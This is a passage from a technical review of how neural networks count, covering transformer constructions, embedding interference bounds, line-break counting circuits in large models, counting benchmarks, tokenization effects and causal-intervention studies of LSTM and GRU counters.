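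In the same way, keeping the marker's share of 0.1 only at the two b's gives an average of 0.02. The values 0.16 and 0.02 are the square of the number of a's (16) and the number of b's (2), each divided by 100. Because the divisor is the same, the model can compare them directly, and 0.16 > 0.02 gives the right answer. More multiplications take more layers, at most one per degree of the polynomial.

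The method can't handle parity. Sälzer and colleagues study a closely related class of transformers that have no positional encoding and attend equally to all the top-scoring tokens. They prove that this class can express these polynomial conditions and no others, which rules out parity.

A proof of this kind shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. For example, researchers have constructed transformers that use positional encodings to compute parity, yet Sälzer and colleagues cite several studies in which transformers learned to compare two counts efficiently but did not learn parity.

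Sälzer and colleagues trained small transformers on some of their polynomial conditions. The models read strings of a's and b's and predicted whether the number of b's was at most the number of a's raised to a power from 1 to 5. After training on strings of up to 500 letters, the best models were about 99% accurate on new strings of those lengths and 94% to 97% accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. But the task only requires a yes-or-no answer, so a model that only roughly estimates the two counts can be right whenever the number of b's is far from the limit.

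### What small models learn

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) examines which counting methods one-layer models learn in training. Each model is trained to report, for every token in a sequence, how often that token occurs. For a a b b a c c d a, the correct output is 4 4 2 2 4 2 2 1 4. The experiments vary how the model mixes information between positions and how many hidden units the feed-forward layer has.

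A transformer can count in one pass using either of two strategies. In *relation-based counting*, which CountAttend uses, attention compares each token with the others, so its output already depends on how many of them match. In *inventory-based counting*, which Histogram uses, attention only blends the tokens together, and the feed-forward layer then compares the blend with a stored list of the whole alphabet.

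The strategies need different numbers of hidden units in the feed-forward layer. A comparison produces a single quantity, the number of matches, which has the same meaning for every letter, so one hidden unit can pass it on. An inventory needs about one hidden unit per letter of the alphabet, because each unit has to detect its own letter.

The mixing determines which strategies are possible. If the mixing weights are fixed numbers that don't depend on which tokens are present, the model can't compare tokens, so it has to use an inventory. If the weights come from queries and keys, the model can compare tokens, and without softmax it can also add up the matches directly, because the weights don't have to sum to one.

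Softmax prevents that because its attention weights always sum to 1. If every letter's value vector contains a 1 in some shared coordinate, the attention output in that coordinate is 1 whether there is one match or nine. Adding a start token with a 0 in that coordinate makes the output depend on the number of matches. If the query attends equally to the start token and each match, the start token gets 1/5 of the weight when there are four matches and 1/10 when there are nine.

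When the embeddings have a coordinate for every symbol, the combinations are as follows.

| Mixing of tokens | Strategy | Hidden units that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Inventory-based | One per symbol |
| Comparison without softmax | Relation-based | One |
| Comparison with softmax, no start token | Inventory-based | One per symbol |
| Comparison with softmax and a start token | Relation-based | One |

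So adding one token to the front of the input can change both the method a model uses and the layer size it needs.

The trained models largely followed this pattern, and Behrens and colleagues found signs of both strategies in the learned weights. In models whose design allowed comparison, attention scores between identical symbols were distinct from those between different symbols. In the others, hidden units in the feed-forward layer had become tied to particular symbols. Behrens and colleagues also worked out by hand a set of weights that counts with only four embedding dimensions, but none of their training runs produced it.

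### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

All of these models were small and trained only to count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) looked for a counting mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They studied line breaking, a task that comes up naturally in the model's training text. In documents with a fixed line width, a line breaks when the next word no longer fits, so predicting the break requires knowing how many characters are already on the line. The input doesn't provide this number, because tokens vary in length and aren't labeled with their character counts.

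The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

To see how the model stores the count, the paper averages its internal vectors over all tokens at the same number of characters from the start of a line. This gives 150 average vectors, one for each count. They lie along a twisted curve, with neighbouring counts next to each other. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variation.

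Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. Placing all the counts along a straight line would take only one, but either the vectors for large counts would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without enormous vectors.

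The model computes the count with several attention heads. Each head in the first layer attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then shifts to recent tokens. Whether it is still attending to the line break indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head converts this to characters at about four per token, with a correction if recent tokens are unusually long or short. The line break serves as a reference point, much like the start token in the small models. Together, five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across two layers account for 97%.

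The model also stores the width of each earlier line at its line-break token, on a similar curve. Other heads compare this width with the current count. Their query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a current count scores highest with a line width slightly larger than itself. These heads therefore attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

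One of these heads had similar output with 5 characters left and with 17, so a single head is not enough to measure the space left. Several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two cases. Later layers compare the space left with the length of the word the model is about to produce.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account with causal interventions. In one example, the line width was 50 characters and the current line had 42, leaving room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a line break. Without changing the text, they subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the one for another count. Making this swap only in the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a break.

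They also set those six dimensions to zero across many texts, and removed random dimensions for comparison. Zeroing the six made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. As with the earlier interventions, the swap is more informative than zeroing.

The mechanism gives only an approximate count. Simple classifiers trained to read the count from the model's vectors after its early layers were typically off by about 5 characters.

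Gurnee and colleagues disrupted the model's prediction of a line break by inserting the character pair @@ into ordinary prose while keeping the line length the same. Some of the counting heads attended to @@ as well as to the line break. In files that record changes to software, @@ marks positions where a line count may need to start from somewhere other than the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly came from computer code.

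By the definition used here, the model hasn't learned the exact rule for wrapping text, because prose that contains @@ is still valid input. But it isn't matching stored lines either, because it estimates a quantity that isn't given in its input and compares it with another, at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

### Counts in other large models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found similar curves in other developers' models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, using web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Size did not determine how well a model predicted line breaks. The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of them right, while a much smaller Pythia model got 63.8%, a difference they attribute mainly to training data. They measured where the count can be read from a model's vectors but did not alter the count to see whether the predictions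 changed, so their results don't show that the models use it.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, intervened on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They gave the model two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters) and the start of a third, which the model normally predicts will end at about the same length. They then replaced the internal vectors at the closing marks of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings had between 10 and 24 characters. After this change, the model usually predicted an end close to the shorter length, although the text still contained the longer strings. Three attention heads track the distance to the end, and they align two curves in the same way as the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

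The evidence is more mixed when models count items in a list. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes interventions on six large open models. Shifting the stored count by one item moved the answer by only 0.2 to 0.5 in three of them and had no effect in the other three. Replacing the vectors of the last eight to twelve items with those from a different sequence worked better in some cases. It reset the starting count exactly in 10 of 13 trials with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but in only 7 of 18 with the larger gpt-oss-120b. In the models where the interventions had an effect, the count builds up across the items and reaches the final token only later, so changing the final token alone has little effect.

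## How vocabulary size and embedding dimension limit counting

The Histogram method needs a separate direction for every symbol, and a d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If the vocabulary size m is no larger than d, each symbol can have its own direction. With more symbols than dimensions, some directions overlap, so the count the model reads along one symbol's direction includes contributions from other symbols, which is called *interference*.

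Suppose the vectors for a, b and c all have length 1 and lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The *overlap* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The overlap of a with itself is 1, and its overlap with b or c is −1/2. For the sequence a a b c, the sum of the four vectors has an overlap with a of 2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 1, even though a appears twice.

### How much interference there must be

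The Welch bound, a result from signal theory, gives a minimum for the overlap. If m vectors of length 1 share d dimensions and m is larger than d, the largest overlap between two of them, ignoring its sign, is at least

√((m − d) / (d·(m − 1)))

This illustrative example doesn't come from the papers. With d = 64 and m = 512, the bound is 0.117. Suppose a sequence contains 100 tokens other than the queried one, each with an overlap of that size. If the signs are random, the contributions partly cancel and the typical error is √100 × 0.117, or about 1.2. If the signs agree, as they do when all 100 tokens are the same symbol, the error is about 12. Both errors are larger than the expected count of a given symbol among 100 random tokens, which is only 0.2.

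The same formula also bounds the root-mean-square overlap over all pairs, so the random-sign estimate applies to more than the worst pair. Counts are whole numbers, so rounding removes any error below one half, but at an overlap of 0.117, five tokens can produce a larger error.

Here is the same calculation for other vocabulary sizes, with d fixed at 64:

| Symbols (m) | Lowest possible value of the largest overlap | Typical error from 100 other tokens | Expected count in 100 random tokens |
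|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 65 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 1.54 |
| 128 | 0.089 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 256 | 0.108 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| 512 | 0.117 | 1.17 | 0.20 |

As m passes d, interference rises from zero without a sudden jump. It increases quickly until m is about twice d, then levels off because the bound never exceeds 0.125, however many symbols there are. Beyond that point, the error grows relative to the count mainly because the count shrinks.

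### Four theorems and their conditions

Yehudai and colleagues prove results for two tasks: counting a queried token, and finding the count of the most frequent token.

| Task and model | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queried token, one layer | d at least m | For any length n, some weights count exactly, with d hidden units |
| Queried token, Histogram method | m at least 2d | On some inputs the error is at least of order √n |
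| Most frequent token, one layer | None on the weights or the feed-forward layer | d × heads × bits per number must be at least of the order of m or n, whichever is smaller |
| Most frequent token, any number of layers | d below m, embeddings of bounded length | The model's sensitivity to its input must be at least of order √n · m^(1/d) |

The square-root result describes the worst case. Its proof uses a sequence in which half the tokens are the queried symbol and half are the symbol that overlaps with it most, and it sets n equal to d. For longer sequences with the same d, the argument gives an error that grows in proportion to n. The argument applies only to the Histogram method.

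The third result comes from a communication problem in which two people each hold a set and want to know whether the sets share a member. A sequence can list the first set in its first half and the second set in its second half, with each member written once per set. The highest count in the sequence is then 2 if the sets share a member and 1 if they don't. A one-layer model has to fit its information about the first half into d numbers per head, and the number of bits this takes grows with the size of the sets.

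No choice of weights can get around this limit, but it doesn't depend on how d compares with m. One head with 64 dimensions at 16 bits each carries 1,024 bits, which is plenty for a sequence of 100 tokens. The proof doesn't extend to deeper models, where later layers can use the vectors at every position.

The fourth result covers deeper models. If many symbols share a low-dimensional embedding space, two of them, u and v, must lie close together. Replacing half of n copies of u with v reduces the correct count of u from n to n/2 but barely changes the input vectors, so the model needs large weights to magnify the difference.

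The requirement's growth with vocabulary size depends on m^(1/d), which grows very slowly when d is large. With d = 64, m^(1/d) rises from 1.067 for 64 symbols to 1.102 for 512, an increase of about 3%, which is too small to explain a large loss of accuracy. With d = 2, the same change in vocabulary would nearly triple m^(1/d).

The proof itself uses m^(1/d) − 1, which rises by about half, from 0.067 to 0.102. At these values, its upper bound on the distance between the nearest two symbols is uninformative. The bound is 20 radii, but the symbols lie in a ball where no two points are more than two radii apart. The bound becomes informative only when m exceeds 2^d, which for 64 dimensions is about 18 quintillion symbols.

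The same expression appears in another of their theorems, which says that the error in counting a queried token is at least

N/2 − C / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where N is roughly the length of the sequence and C depends on the weights and the depth. Yehudai and colleagues comment that m^(1/d) approaches 1 as m grows. In fact it increases without limit, and approaches 1 only if d grows while m stays fixed. If it did approach 1, the subtracted term would become enormous and the bound would be useless.

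The theorem still holds despite this mistake, because a larger m does shrink the subtracted term. But it only supports requiring d to grow with the logarithm of m. For 512 symbols, that is roughly nine dimensions, far fewer than 512.

### The decline in trained models

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with embedding dimensions of 16, 32 or 64, using sequences of 50, 100 or 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512 symbols. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. They measured the average absolute error divided by the expected count, so 0.1 means an error of 10% of that count.

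The models counted well with small vocabularies and got steadily worse as the vocabulary grew. Once the vocabulary size m was well above the embedding dimension d, their error reached that of a baseline that always guesses the average count. Accuracy fell much more slowly in models with d = 64 than in models with smaller embeddings. With d = 64 and n = 100, extra layers and heads lowered the error and delayed the decline, but the error of every configuration still rose towards the baseline's as the vocabulary grew.

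Yehudai and colleagues report a gradual decline in their results, although their abstract describes "a strict performance drop at the theoretical threshold". A gradual decline is more plausible, because interference is tiny when the vocabulary size is only one more than the embedding dimension (m = d + 1), so there is no reason to expect a sudden drop there.

The error measure makes the decline harder to interpret. The main text divides the error by n/m, whereas the appendix gives the denominator as n/m + 1 because the queried token always occurs at least once. For 100 tokens and 512 symbols, these denominators are about 0.2 and 1.2, a sixfold difference. Both shrink as m grows, so a model whose absolute error stayed constant would appear to get worse.

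Yehudai and colleagues also trained models with 32 symbols and 50 tokens, then tested them on sequences of up to 400 tokens. The error rose sharply as soon as sequences exceeded 50 tokens. They conclude that the models hadn't learned a general counting procedure. That may be true, but models like these, which use a learned vector for each position, fail on longer inputs whatever procedure they have learned, as in the experiment by Singh and colleagues.

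Tests with 64 symbols have a similar flaw, since half the symbols had untrained embeddings. To address this, the researchers replaced the learned embeddings with either fixed random vectors or the token's numerical value. Both worked on unseen symbols, and their absolute error stayed flat as the vocabulary grew. Numerical values put all the symbols along one line, which is about as crowded as an embedding can be, so their success is some evidence against the crowding explanation. However, the counts get smaller as the vocabulary grows, so a flat absolute error is a larger error relative to the count.

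### Does interference explain the decline?

The Histogram method fails when the vocabulary size m is well above the embedding dimension d, because token embeddings interfere with each other. A transformer can instead use CountAttend, which works with roughly log m dimensions because softmax can suppress tokens that overlap only slightly with the query.

In the earlier example, 100 other tokens each overlap with the query by 0.117. If a matching token scores S, each of the others scores 0.117·S, and together they add 100·exp(−0.883·S) to the count. This falls to 0.5 at S = 6.0 and to 0.2 at S = 7. If all symbols were at right angles, it would fall to 0.5 at S = 5.3, so in the best case crowding raises the required score only slightly. With randomly chosen directions, the closest two symbols would overlap by roughly 0.55, and in the worst case S would have to be about 12 to bring the added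 amount down to 0.5.

The harder part of CountAttend is turning the attention weight back into a count, and its difficulty depends on sequence length, not vocabulary size. The theorems therefore don't explain the decline at d = 64. They show that the other method fails, but not why models don't learn CountAttend instead.

The models with large vocabularies may have had too few examples of each symbol. Yehudai and colleagues trained every model for 3,000 steps with 512 sequences per step. If each sequence has one query, each symbol was the query about 96,000 times with a vocabulary of 16 but only about 3,000 times with a vocabulary of 512. Models with more dimensions did better on the same number of examples, as the crowding explanation predicts, but they also had more weights. Training longer on the larger vocabularies would help separate these explanations.

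### Small models that count with fewer dimensions than symbols

Behrens and colleagues found that some trained models count almost perfectly with an embedding dimension smaller than the vocabulary size. They used a vocabulary of 32 symbols and sequences of ten tokens. They tried 14 values between 1 and 128 for both the embedding dimension and the number of hidden units in the feed-forward layer, with five runs per combination.

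Short sequences help because only a few other tokens can interfere, and rounding removes errors below its margin. Behrens and colleagues work out how many dimensions are enough for each way of mixing tokens. The first three rows assume that the symbols are spread as evenly as the Welch bound allows.

| Mixing of tokens | Hidden units | Dimensions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 32 | 29 |
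| Comparison without softmax | 1 | 30 |
| Comparison without softmax | 32 | 8 |
| Comparison with softmax and a start token | 1 | 8 |
| Comparison with softmax, no start token | 32 | 8 |

The paper gives 7 where the table has 8, but its formulas round up to 8. The researchers couldn't find suitable vectors by hand for the first two rows, but for the third they found vectors with 12 dimensions. In the softmax rows, each symbol's embedding is essentially its number written in binary, so the dimension grows with log m. The smallest trained models that solved the task came close to this size. The hand-built solution with four dimensions needs much more precise arithmetic.

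The width of the feed-forward layer could matter as much as the embedding dimension. With at least 32 dimensions, models that compare tokens and have a start token got close to 100% accuracy with a single hidden unit, and one with 45 dimensions and two hidden units reached 99.9%. Models with softmax but no start token did poorly with one hidden unit even when they had enough dimensions, but one with 32 dimensions and 32 hidden units reached 99.5%.

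When Behrens and colleagues extended the sequences to 30 tokens without extending the training, accuracy fell even at sizes where a solution exists. This supports the view that some of the failures in these experiments come from training rather than from models being too small. The task also matters. Mahajne and Moldwin's model handles 12 tokens in two dimensions because it only has to retrieve one of them, not count them.

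### Pretrained models from 2024

Large language models normally have far more tokens than dimensions. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, according to *Representational Capacity* (2026). The Welch bound for these numbers is 0.015, so an interfering token would have to appear about 34 times to shift a count by one half.

The same paper argues that trained embeddings contain far more nearly orthogonal directions than random vectors would, because a standard formula allows only 277. But the formula gives a lower bound on how many can fit, and 4,096 dimensions have room for 4,096 exactly orthogonal directions. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well trained embeddings avoid interference.

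Yehudai and colleagues tested four small models released in 2024: Phi 3.5 Mini (about 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). The models had to immediately output how often a number occurred in a list. Llama and Gemma got much worse as the lists grew from 5 to 30 items. Qwen and Phi, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic reasoning data, did much better but also got worse as the lists grew.

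Yehudai and colleagues take this as support for their theory. However, the lists contained only two, four or eight distinct numbers, and each of these models has far more than eight dimensions. Because m was always below d, the test can't show that crossing the threshold matters. The test also used only ten lists for each combination of length and vocabulary.

Letting Gemma 2 write out its reasoning didn't prevent the decline. On one list it wrote a short program, made up the program's output and answered 10 instead of 11. On another it went through the items one by one but included a 2 that wasn't in the list, so it counted seven instead of six.

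Behrens and colleagues found similar results with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on lists of ten letters, animals or months. Both models were rarely right when the count was above five.

### Newer models, with and without written reasoning

By 2026, models could count short lists fairly reliably. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models had to give the length of lists with up to 20 items. The 2-billion-parameter model was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion model 96% and the 9-billion model 100%.

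Models still miscount longer sequences. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tested 205 models on counting identical items, such as a, a, a, a, without tools. The median model gave the exact count more often than not for sequences of up to 50 items, and the best model did so up to 627. Among well-known models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. Accuracy typically stayed near 100% and then collapsed over a narrow range of lengths.

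These sequences contain only one kind of item and one separator, so crowding among many counted symbols can't be what stops the models. The choice of symbol and separator still makes a difference. One model counted up to 89 when commas separated the a's, but only up to 19 when section signs did.

The effect of written reasoning depends on what the model has to count. Among 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in this limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many output tokens. Some models gained a lot and others lost. The paper's explanation is that the items are identical, so a model that writes "37" partway through can't tell later which "a" that number referred to.

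Reasoning helps models a great deal when the items they count differ. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid records about cities in long passages and asked models how many there were. They compared 12 pairs of models or settings, with and without reasoning. In passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without reasoning was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Across passages of up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning improved average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

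Without reasoning, the models attended to all the records at once when giving the answer. With reasoning, they listed the records one at a time and attended mainly to the next one. In a causal intervention on Qwen3-8B, the researchers replaced the internal state at one list item with the state from the next item. In 24 of 30 trials, the model skipped a record and continued as if it had listed it. This never happened in the control trials, where the researchers put back the model's own state.

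Each step can still go wrong. If the model has an independent 1% chance of missing each record, its chance of finding all twenty is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Longer passages make each retrieval less reliable, which lowers that chance further.

Shan and colleagues also trained two small four-layer transformers from scratch on a similar task, counting how often any of three characters occurred in 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare. The model that learned to list each occurrence before answering reached 95% accuracy, while the one that answered directly stalled at 21%. Both had the same architecture and input vocabulary, so the ratio of m to d doesn't explain the gap.

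Vocabulary size can also matter when the model selects an output token. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) describes a model whose internal vectors contain the count almost perfectly for counts up to seven, but whose most likely next token is never the correct digit. Among about 152,000 possible tokens, the correct digit ranks 9th when the count is 1 and 70th when it is 7. Adjusting only the output weights for the nine digits raised accuracy to 60%. Part of the original failure may have come from a tendency to start the answer with something other than a digit, rather than from an inability to count.

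### Counting letters inside tokens

Counting letters in ordinary text adds another difficulty, because a language model doesn't receive letters. A *tokenizer* first cuts the text into common pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. The "str" at the start of "strawberry" may become a single token, whose number doesn't show that it contains an r.

This doesn't make exact counting impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a text is the sum of the numbers of r's in its tokens. A model could store how many of each letter every token contains and add these up. But it has to learn those numbers from training data that rarely states them.

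Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested how much the cutting matters by adding separators to random strings of a's and b's. They used 1,000 strings for each range of lengths. For strings of 30 to 40 letters, GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, counted the a's with this accuracy:

| Format of the string | Immediate answer | With written steps |
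|---|---|---|
| abba | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| a b b a | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| a, b, b, a | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 7.9% | 56.1% |

The quotation marks make every letter its own token. That made a big difference when the model wrote out its steps and almost none when it answered at once, so tokenization wasn't the only obstacle at this length. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only with written steps. It improved from 50.6% on the plain strings to 91.4% with commas and 87.3% with quotation marks. They suspect it did slightly worse with quotation marks than with commas because the extra tokens made its written steps too long.

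GPT-4o mini also counted rare letters better than common ones. With written steps and quotation marks, it counted b correctly in 70.8% of the longest strings and a in 56.1%. If tokenization alone explained the errors, the two letters should have been equally easy to count in that format.

*CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on letters within words, found a smaller effect from tokenization. Counting accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and only weakly on how the tokenizer split the word. The two findings are compatible because words are short and contain few copies of any letter, while Zhang and colleagues used long strings that no model would have seen as words.

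Counting the r's in "strawberry", the best-known example, has become a poor test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows screenshots from November 2025 in which leading models answer the standard question correctly but fail on variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The paper suggests that developers had trained the models on the standard question. A memorized answer would be a clear shortcut. However, the examples were picked after a few attempts to trip the models up, so they don't show how often the models failed.

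## What LSTMs and transformers compute when they reproduce a quantity

In the quantity-reproduction task, a network reads some D's and a trigger T and must then produce the same number of R's. To stop at the right point, it needs activations that depend on how many D's it has read and how many R's it has produced. LSTMs and small transformers usually compute these in different ways.

### How an LSTM holds a count

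An LSTM updates each number in its memory like this:

new memory = keep × old memory + enter × candidate

"Keep" and "enter" are two of the gates, each with a value between 0 and 1. The network computes the candidate, a number between −1 and 1, from the current token and its own previous output. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that these parts can form a counter. If both gates are 1 and the candidate is +1 for a D and −1 for an R, the memory goes up by one for each D and down by one for each R. The design sets no upper limit on this count.

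In practice the gates fall slightly short of 1. Each gate is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that approaches 1 as its input grows. (In 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly 1 once the input passes about 17.) A keep gate of 0.99 needs an input of only 4.6, but it loses 1% of the memory at every step. After 100 D's the memory holds

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 63

The loss continues on the way down, so the memory gets back to zero too early:

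| Keep gate | Memory after 20 D's | Memory after 100 D's | R's needed to bring 100 D's back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18.2 | 63.4 | 49 |
| 0.999 | 19.8 | 95.2 | 91 |
| 0.9999 | 20.0 | 99.5 | 99 |

Training could compensate by making the steps down smaller than the steps up, but any given ratio between them is exact for only one quantity. With a keep gate of 0.99, the step up has to be 1.22 times the step down for 20 D's and 2.73 times for 100. A single ratio can be close enough for every quantity in the training range and still fail on larger ones.

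Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Their plots show particular numbers in the memory rising and falling with the count. The networks stayed accurate well past the training range, then began to accept one b too many. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to unsaturated gates, which might, for example, add 0.99 for each a but subtract only 0.98 for each b. After 50 a's and 50 b's, the memory would then hold 0.5 instead of 0.

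They also trained a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. A GRU ties the two gates together, so if it keeps 90% of the old value, it takes in 10% of the new one. This keeps its values between −1 and 1, so it can count only in steps small enough for the total to stay in that range. The trained GRU already accepted one b too many at 39 a's, although its training data included strings with up to 100.

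*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) used strings of brackets, in which the number of open brackets can rise and fall many times. After each bracket, the network had to predict which brackets could come next, and a closing bracket is possible only if some bracket is still open. In all ten runs, LSTMs with three hidden units got every test string of the training lengths right. With six independent types of bracket, six of the eight units in one network closely tracked the six counts of open brackets. The same design failed when brackets of two types had to nest properly, so that ( [ ) ] is invalid. That requires remembering the order of the open brackets, which a count doesn't record, and the best LSTM got only 48% of the strings of the training lengths right.

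A later paper, *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022), reports that gates rarely saturate in ordinary training and that exact counting doesn't occur. Even the simplest network, with one memory cell and no gates, can count exactly only if it multiplies its old value by exactly 1 and its steps up and down cancel. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) proved which conditions are necessary and sufficient for such a network and found that standard training generally doesn't meet them. A trained LSTM can therefore have the right procedure but carry it out with a small error at each step.

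### Three procedures with the same output

In the plots from the early studies, some memory values rise and fall with the count, but this doesn't establish that the network uses those values to decide when to stop. Grant and colleagues tested this with causal interventions on LSTMs, GRUs and small transformers.

Grant and colleagues used sequences of 1 to 20 D's, a range they chose to match an experiment with people. They left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training. The main version of the task has three kinds of D, which the network has to count together, and a separate token R for the responses. They trained five networks per condition and analysed only those with more than 99% accuracy on a test covering all 20 quantities. Getting one quantity wrong every time would lower accuracy by 5 percentage points, so the networks they analysed could handle the four missing quantities too.

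They compared three procedures:

- **One counter.** Add 1 for each D and subtract 1 for each R. After the trigger, stop when the counter reaches 0.
- **Two counters.** Count the D's and the R's separately, and stop when the counts are equal.
- **Re-summing.** Keep no running count. At every step, go back over the whole input, give each D the value +1 and each R the value −1, and stop when the sum is 0.

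All three procedures are correct for every quantity, so all three are rules in this report's sense. Their outputs match on every test input, but the interventions can distinguish them because the procedures store different intermediate numbers.

Suppose a network has read D D D D T R, so three more R's should follow. A researcher takes a number from a second run, in which the network has read D D D D D T R R R, and puts it in place of the corresponding number in the first run. The effect depends on which number it is:

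| Number taken from the second run | Its value there | R's that should now follow |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 |
| The single counter | 2 | 2 |
| The count of D's | 5 | 4 |
| The count of R's | 3 | 1 |

If the network re-sums its input, neither running count exists. Changing the internal state at the latest token should then not change the later output, because the network can still add up the original tokens.

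### Finding the count in the hidden state

It is hard to know which part of the network to swap. Most of Grant and colleagues' networks have hidden states of 128 numbers, and the count may be spread over many of them. In a smaller LSTM with 20 units, two units visibly tracked the count, but transferring both from one run to another changed the output as the one-counter procedure predicts only 39.9% of the time. The errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

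Grant and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the hidden state by learning a rotation of the 128-dimensional space, so that a chosen block of the new coordinates holds the count and the others hold everything else. The researchers swap that block between two runs, rotate the state back, and let the network continue. Training changes only the rotation, not the network's weights. They trained the rotation on 10,000 such swaps, then tested it on new ones. The *alignment score* is the share of new swaps after which the network produces every remaining R and the end marker as the procedure predicts.

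In the 20-unit LSTM, swapping along a single learned direction that draws on all the units scored 82.6%, about twice as much as swapping the two conspicuous units. This test used a more flexible map than a rotation. Along that direction the state moves in nearly equal steps, except that it takes an extra step up at the trigger and then two steps down at the first R. The network gets the right result without following the program line by line.

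### One counter, with exceptions

Here are the scores for the recurrent networks under a rotation:

| Network and tokens | One counter | Two counters: number of D's | Two counters: number of R's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, three kinds of D | 99.3% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| LSTM, one kind of D | 98.9% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
| LSTM, same token in both phases | 95.8% | 86.0% | 80.1% |
| GRU, three kinds of D | 94.6% | 48.1% | 41.7% |
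| GRU, one kind of D | 90.8% | 60.6% | 47.7% |
| GRU, same token in both phases | 37.0% | 25.0% | 40.2% |

When the D's and R's are different tokens, a single counter fits the networks much better than two counters do. Two counters still score around 50%, but a network with one counter will pass many of the two-counter tests, because until the trigger arrives both procedures hold the same value, the number of D's so far. The scores therefore don't mean that the networks use two counters half the time.

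The counter is somewhat graded. In a GRU, swaps worked less reliably when the counts were large or far apart. People show similar effects when they compare numbers. Grant and colleagues suggest that practice may be part of the reason, since a network that counts to 15 also practices the smaller numbers. The rotation was also trained on more swaps with small counts, so some of the errors may come from the measuring method rather than the network.

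Wider GRUs aligned better than narrow ones, even though many of the narrow ones solved the task. This may be because two directions in a larger space are more likely to be nearly perpendicular, so a rotation can separate the count from other information, but the study doesn't test this. A low score in a narrow network may therefore mean only that its count overlaps with other information.

Accuracy and alignment also rose at about the same time during training. If the GRUs had first learned a separate answer for each quantity and only later combined them into a counter, accuracy should have risen before alignment.

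The single-counter account fails for GRUs when the same token, C, is used in both phases, so that three C's and a trigger should be followed by three more C's. Each C must then raise the count before the trigger and lower it afterward. The LSTMs still fit the single counter at 95.8%, but the GRUs scored only 37.0%.

Grant and colleagues plotted the states of one of these GRUs. After the trigger, the state jumps back to the start and moves in the same direction as before, at a speed that depends on the quantity. That suggested a fourth procedure, which always covers a distance of 20 but takes larger steps for smaller quantities, such as steps of 4 for five C's. This procedure scored only 58.1% under a rotation, so it isn't a good description of the GRU either.

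### When the alignment is too flexible

Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with any invertible linear map. A rotation keeps the count at right angles to everything else in the hidden state, whereas a general linear map lets them overlap. The same-token GRUs' score for the single counter rose from 37.0% to 99.1%. Unfortunately, the two-counter scores also rose, to 97.4% for the first count and 98.1% for the second.

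Both descriptions could fit, though they can't both be the one true description, because the single counter is the number of D's minus the number of R's, and a linear map can perform that subtraction. A high score under such a map means that a researcher can recover the number and use it to control the network, but it doesn't show which number the network itself uses. The map can't fit everything, though. The procedure with variable steps reached 72.2% in a GRU trained on distinct tokens and 89.4% in one trained on the same token.

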